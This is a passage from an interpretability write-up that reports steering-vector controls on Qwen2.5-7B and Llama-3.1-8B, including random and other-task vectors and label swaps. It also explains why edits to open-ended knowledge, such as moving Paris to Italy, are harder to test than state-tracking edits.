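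| Intervention at one layer | Qwen2.5-7B, past tense | Llama-3.1-8B, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Steering vector at natural size | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Activation copied from the correct prompt | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Vector for another task, same length | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| Random vector, same length | 0.18 | −0.32 |

At natural size, the vector is as long as the difference between the activations on the correct and shuffled prompts. The full vectors were 77 and 26 times that length, so they did not work by restoring the model's usual activation at that layer. The state edit needed only a change about as large as the normal difference between two states.

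The row for another task's vector shows that, in Qwen, a vector built for a different task restored the past tense at least as well as the past-tense vector did. Successful steering in Qwen therefore doesn't even show that the vector carries information about the past tense. In Llama, only the past-tense vector had a clear effect.

In another experiment, similar to the move-swap control, Shih and colleagues assigned the correct answer to one of two arbitrary labels and then swapped the labels. Without steering, Qwen followed the assignment in 93% of pairs and Llama in 70%. If the steering vector strengthened the correct answer itself, it should have favoured the other label after the swap. It did not in either model, and part of its effect stayed with the same label whatever that label meant.

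### Why open-ended knowledge is harder to test

The state-tracking test works because the researchers know every state, every move and the result of every combination. Suppose someone edits the activation at "Paris" so that the country changes from France to Italy, and treats follow-up questions as the next moves. When asked about the language, the model should now answer "Italian". A question about the currency can't test the edit, because both countries use the euro. For many other questions, such as which sea is nearest, nobody knows what the right answer would be if Paris were in Italy. The model may also lack the knowledge to answer a follow-up question, in which case a wrong answer isn't evidence about the edit.

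It is also hard to know where to edit. The word "Paris" is still in the prompt, so later layers can retrieve France again, and the model may represent the country at several positions. Fine-tuning on written states avoided this problem by giving the sign its own token, but the success of the state edit may then depend on that training, as the two comparison models suggest.

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by putting the rule in the prompt. Mazaheri did this with a different table of letters in each prompt. Gandikota and colleagues did something similar with pictures, having the model look up a copied location. In both experiments, the answer depended on the copied value and on something specific to the current run, as it does when the next move changes in Q8.

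Running such a test at every layer would show where the model can compute from an edited value. Shih and colleagues report the Q8 edit only at layer 12 and a neighbouring layer. If the connection at layer 22 carries nearly all of the effect, edits to the same token should stop working above that layer, although a probe may still read the sign there perfectly.
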